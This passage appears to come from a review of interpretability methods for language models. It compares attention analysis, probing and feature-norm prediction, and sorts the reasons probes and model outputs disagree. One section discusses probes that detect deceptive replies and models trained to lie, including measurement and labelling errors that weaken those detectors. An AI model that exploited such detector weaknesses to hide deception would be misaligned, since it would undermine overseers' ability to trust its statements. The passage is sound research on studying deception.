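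*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) examines and rejects both kinds of evidence. For attention, the researchers tested the assumption that a position in a deep layer still represents the word that entered there. By the middle layers, hidden states were much less similar to the original word embeddings. Attention maps also still looked linguistically structured after the researchers had shuffled the embeddings or swapped positions. The paper gives no figures for these results, which makes them hard to weigh. Lower similarity also doesn't mean the word is gone. Li and Subramani's probes, for example, could still recover a word's inflection at every layer.

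The other half of the paper builds on Herasimchyk and colleagues' work on predicting feature norms, using BERT's context-free embeddings. On one list of properties, the score was 0.25 with real data and 0.10 with shuffled data. These clearly differ, though the paper describes such scores as "nearly the same", and each is close to the highest score the method could reach on its data (0.27 and 0.13). It is more telling that replacing correct categories with random ones lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. Because one half studies relations between words and the other studies properties of single words, the paper gives reason for caution about each method separately but doesn't show whether attention and hidden states agree.

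### Sorting the disagreements by cause

When two methods give different results for the same model, one of the measurements may be wrong, the task may be harder under one method than the other, or the model may contain information that it does not use.

| Disagreement | Likely cause | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax probes don't predict BLiMP scores | Different targets, and too few models to detect a moderate link | More models and languages, with probes for the subject's number |
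| A truth probe beats the model's answers on CREAK | Task demands | Better prompts, or fine-tuning on the task |
| A probe ranks first an answer that the model never writes | Unused information, perhaps with task demands | Shift the hidden state towards the answer and see whether the model writes it |
| Probes miss lies that training has instilled | Wrong cues in the training data, or wrong labels | Verify the belief first, then test on several kinds of lie |

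Measurement error can be large. Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 experiment in which a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. Labels can also be wrong. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such contrary beliefs in seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, so a detector that finds no lie there may be right. They also report errors in the labels of the harmful-context lies, the type on which the probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* did worst.

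Task demands explain at least part of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's on factual questions. Liu and colleagues trained their probe on labelled examples, but the model had to answer without any. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and CREAK, by 6.9 and 4.0 points. The probe stayed ahead only on BoolQ, by 1.7 points. Before fine-tuning, the model had performed at chance on CREAK and the probe had led by 12 points, so most of that lead probably came from the probe's training on the task.

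Unused information is the hardest cause to establish. Amnesic probing provides a fairly clear case, because removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not harm its predictions. The case is less certain for the answers that models never write in Gekhman and colleagues' study. Models can use some of this information, since they rank answers better when asked to check them than when they have to produce them. To find out whether the rest is unused, researchers would have to change the hidden states along the direction the probe found and see whether the missing answer appears.
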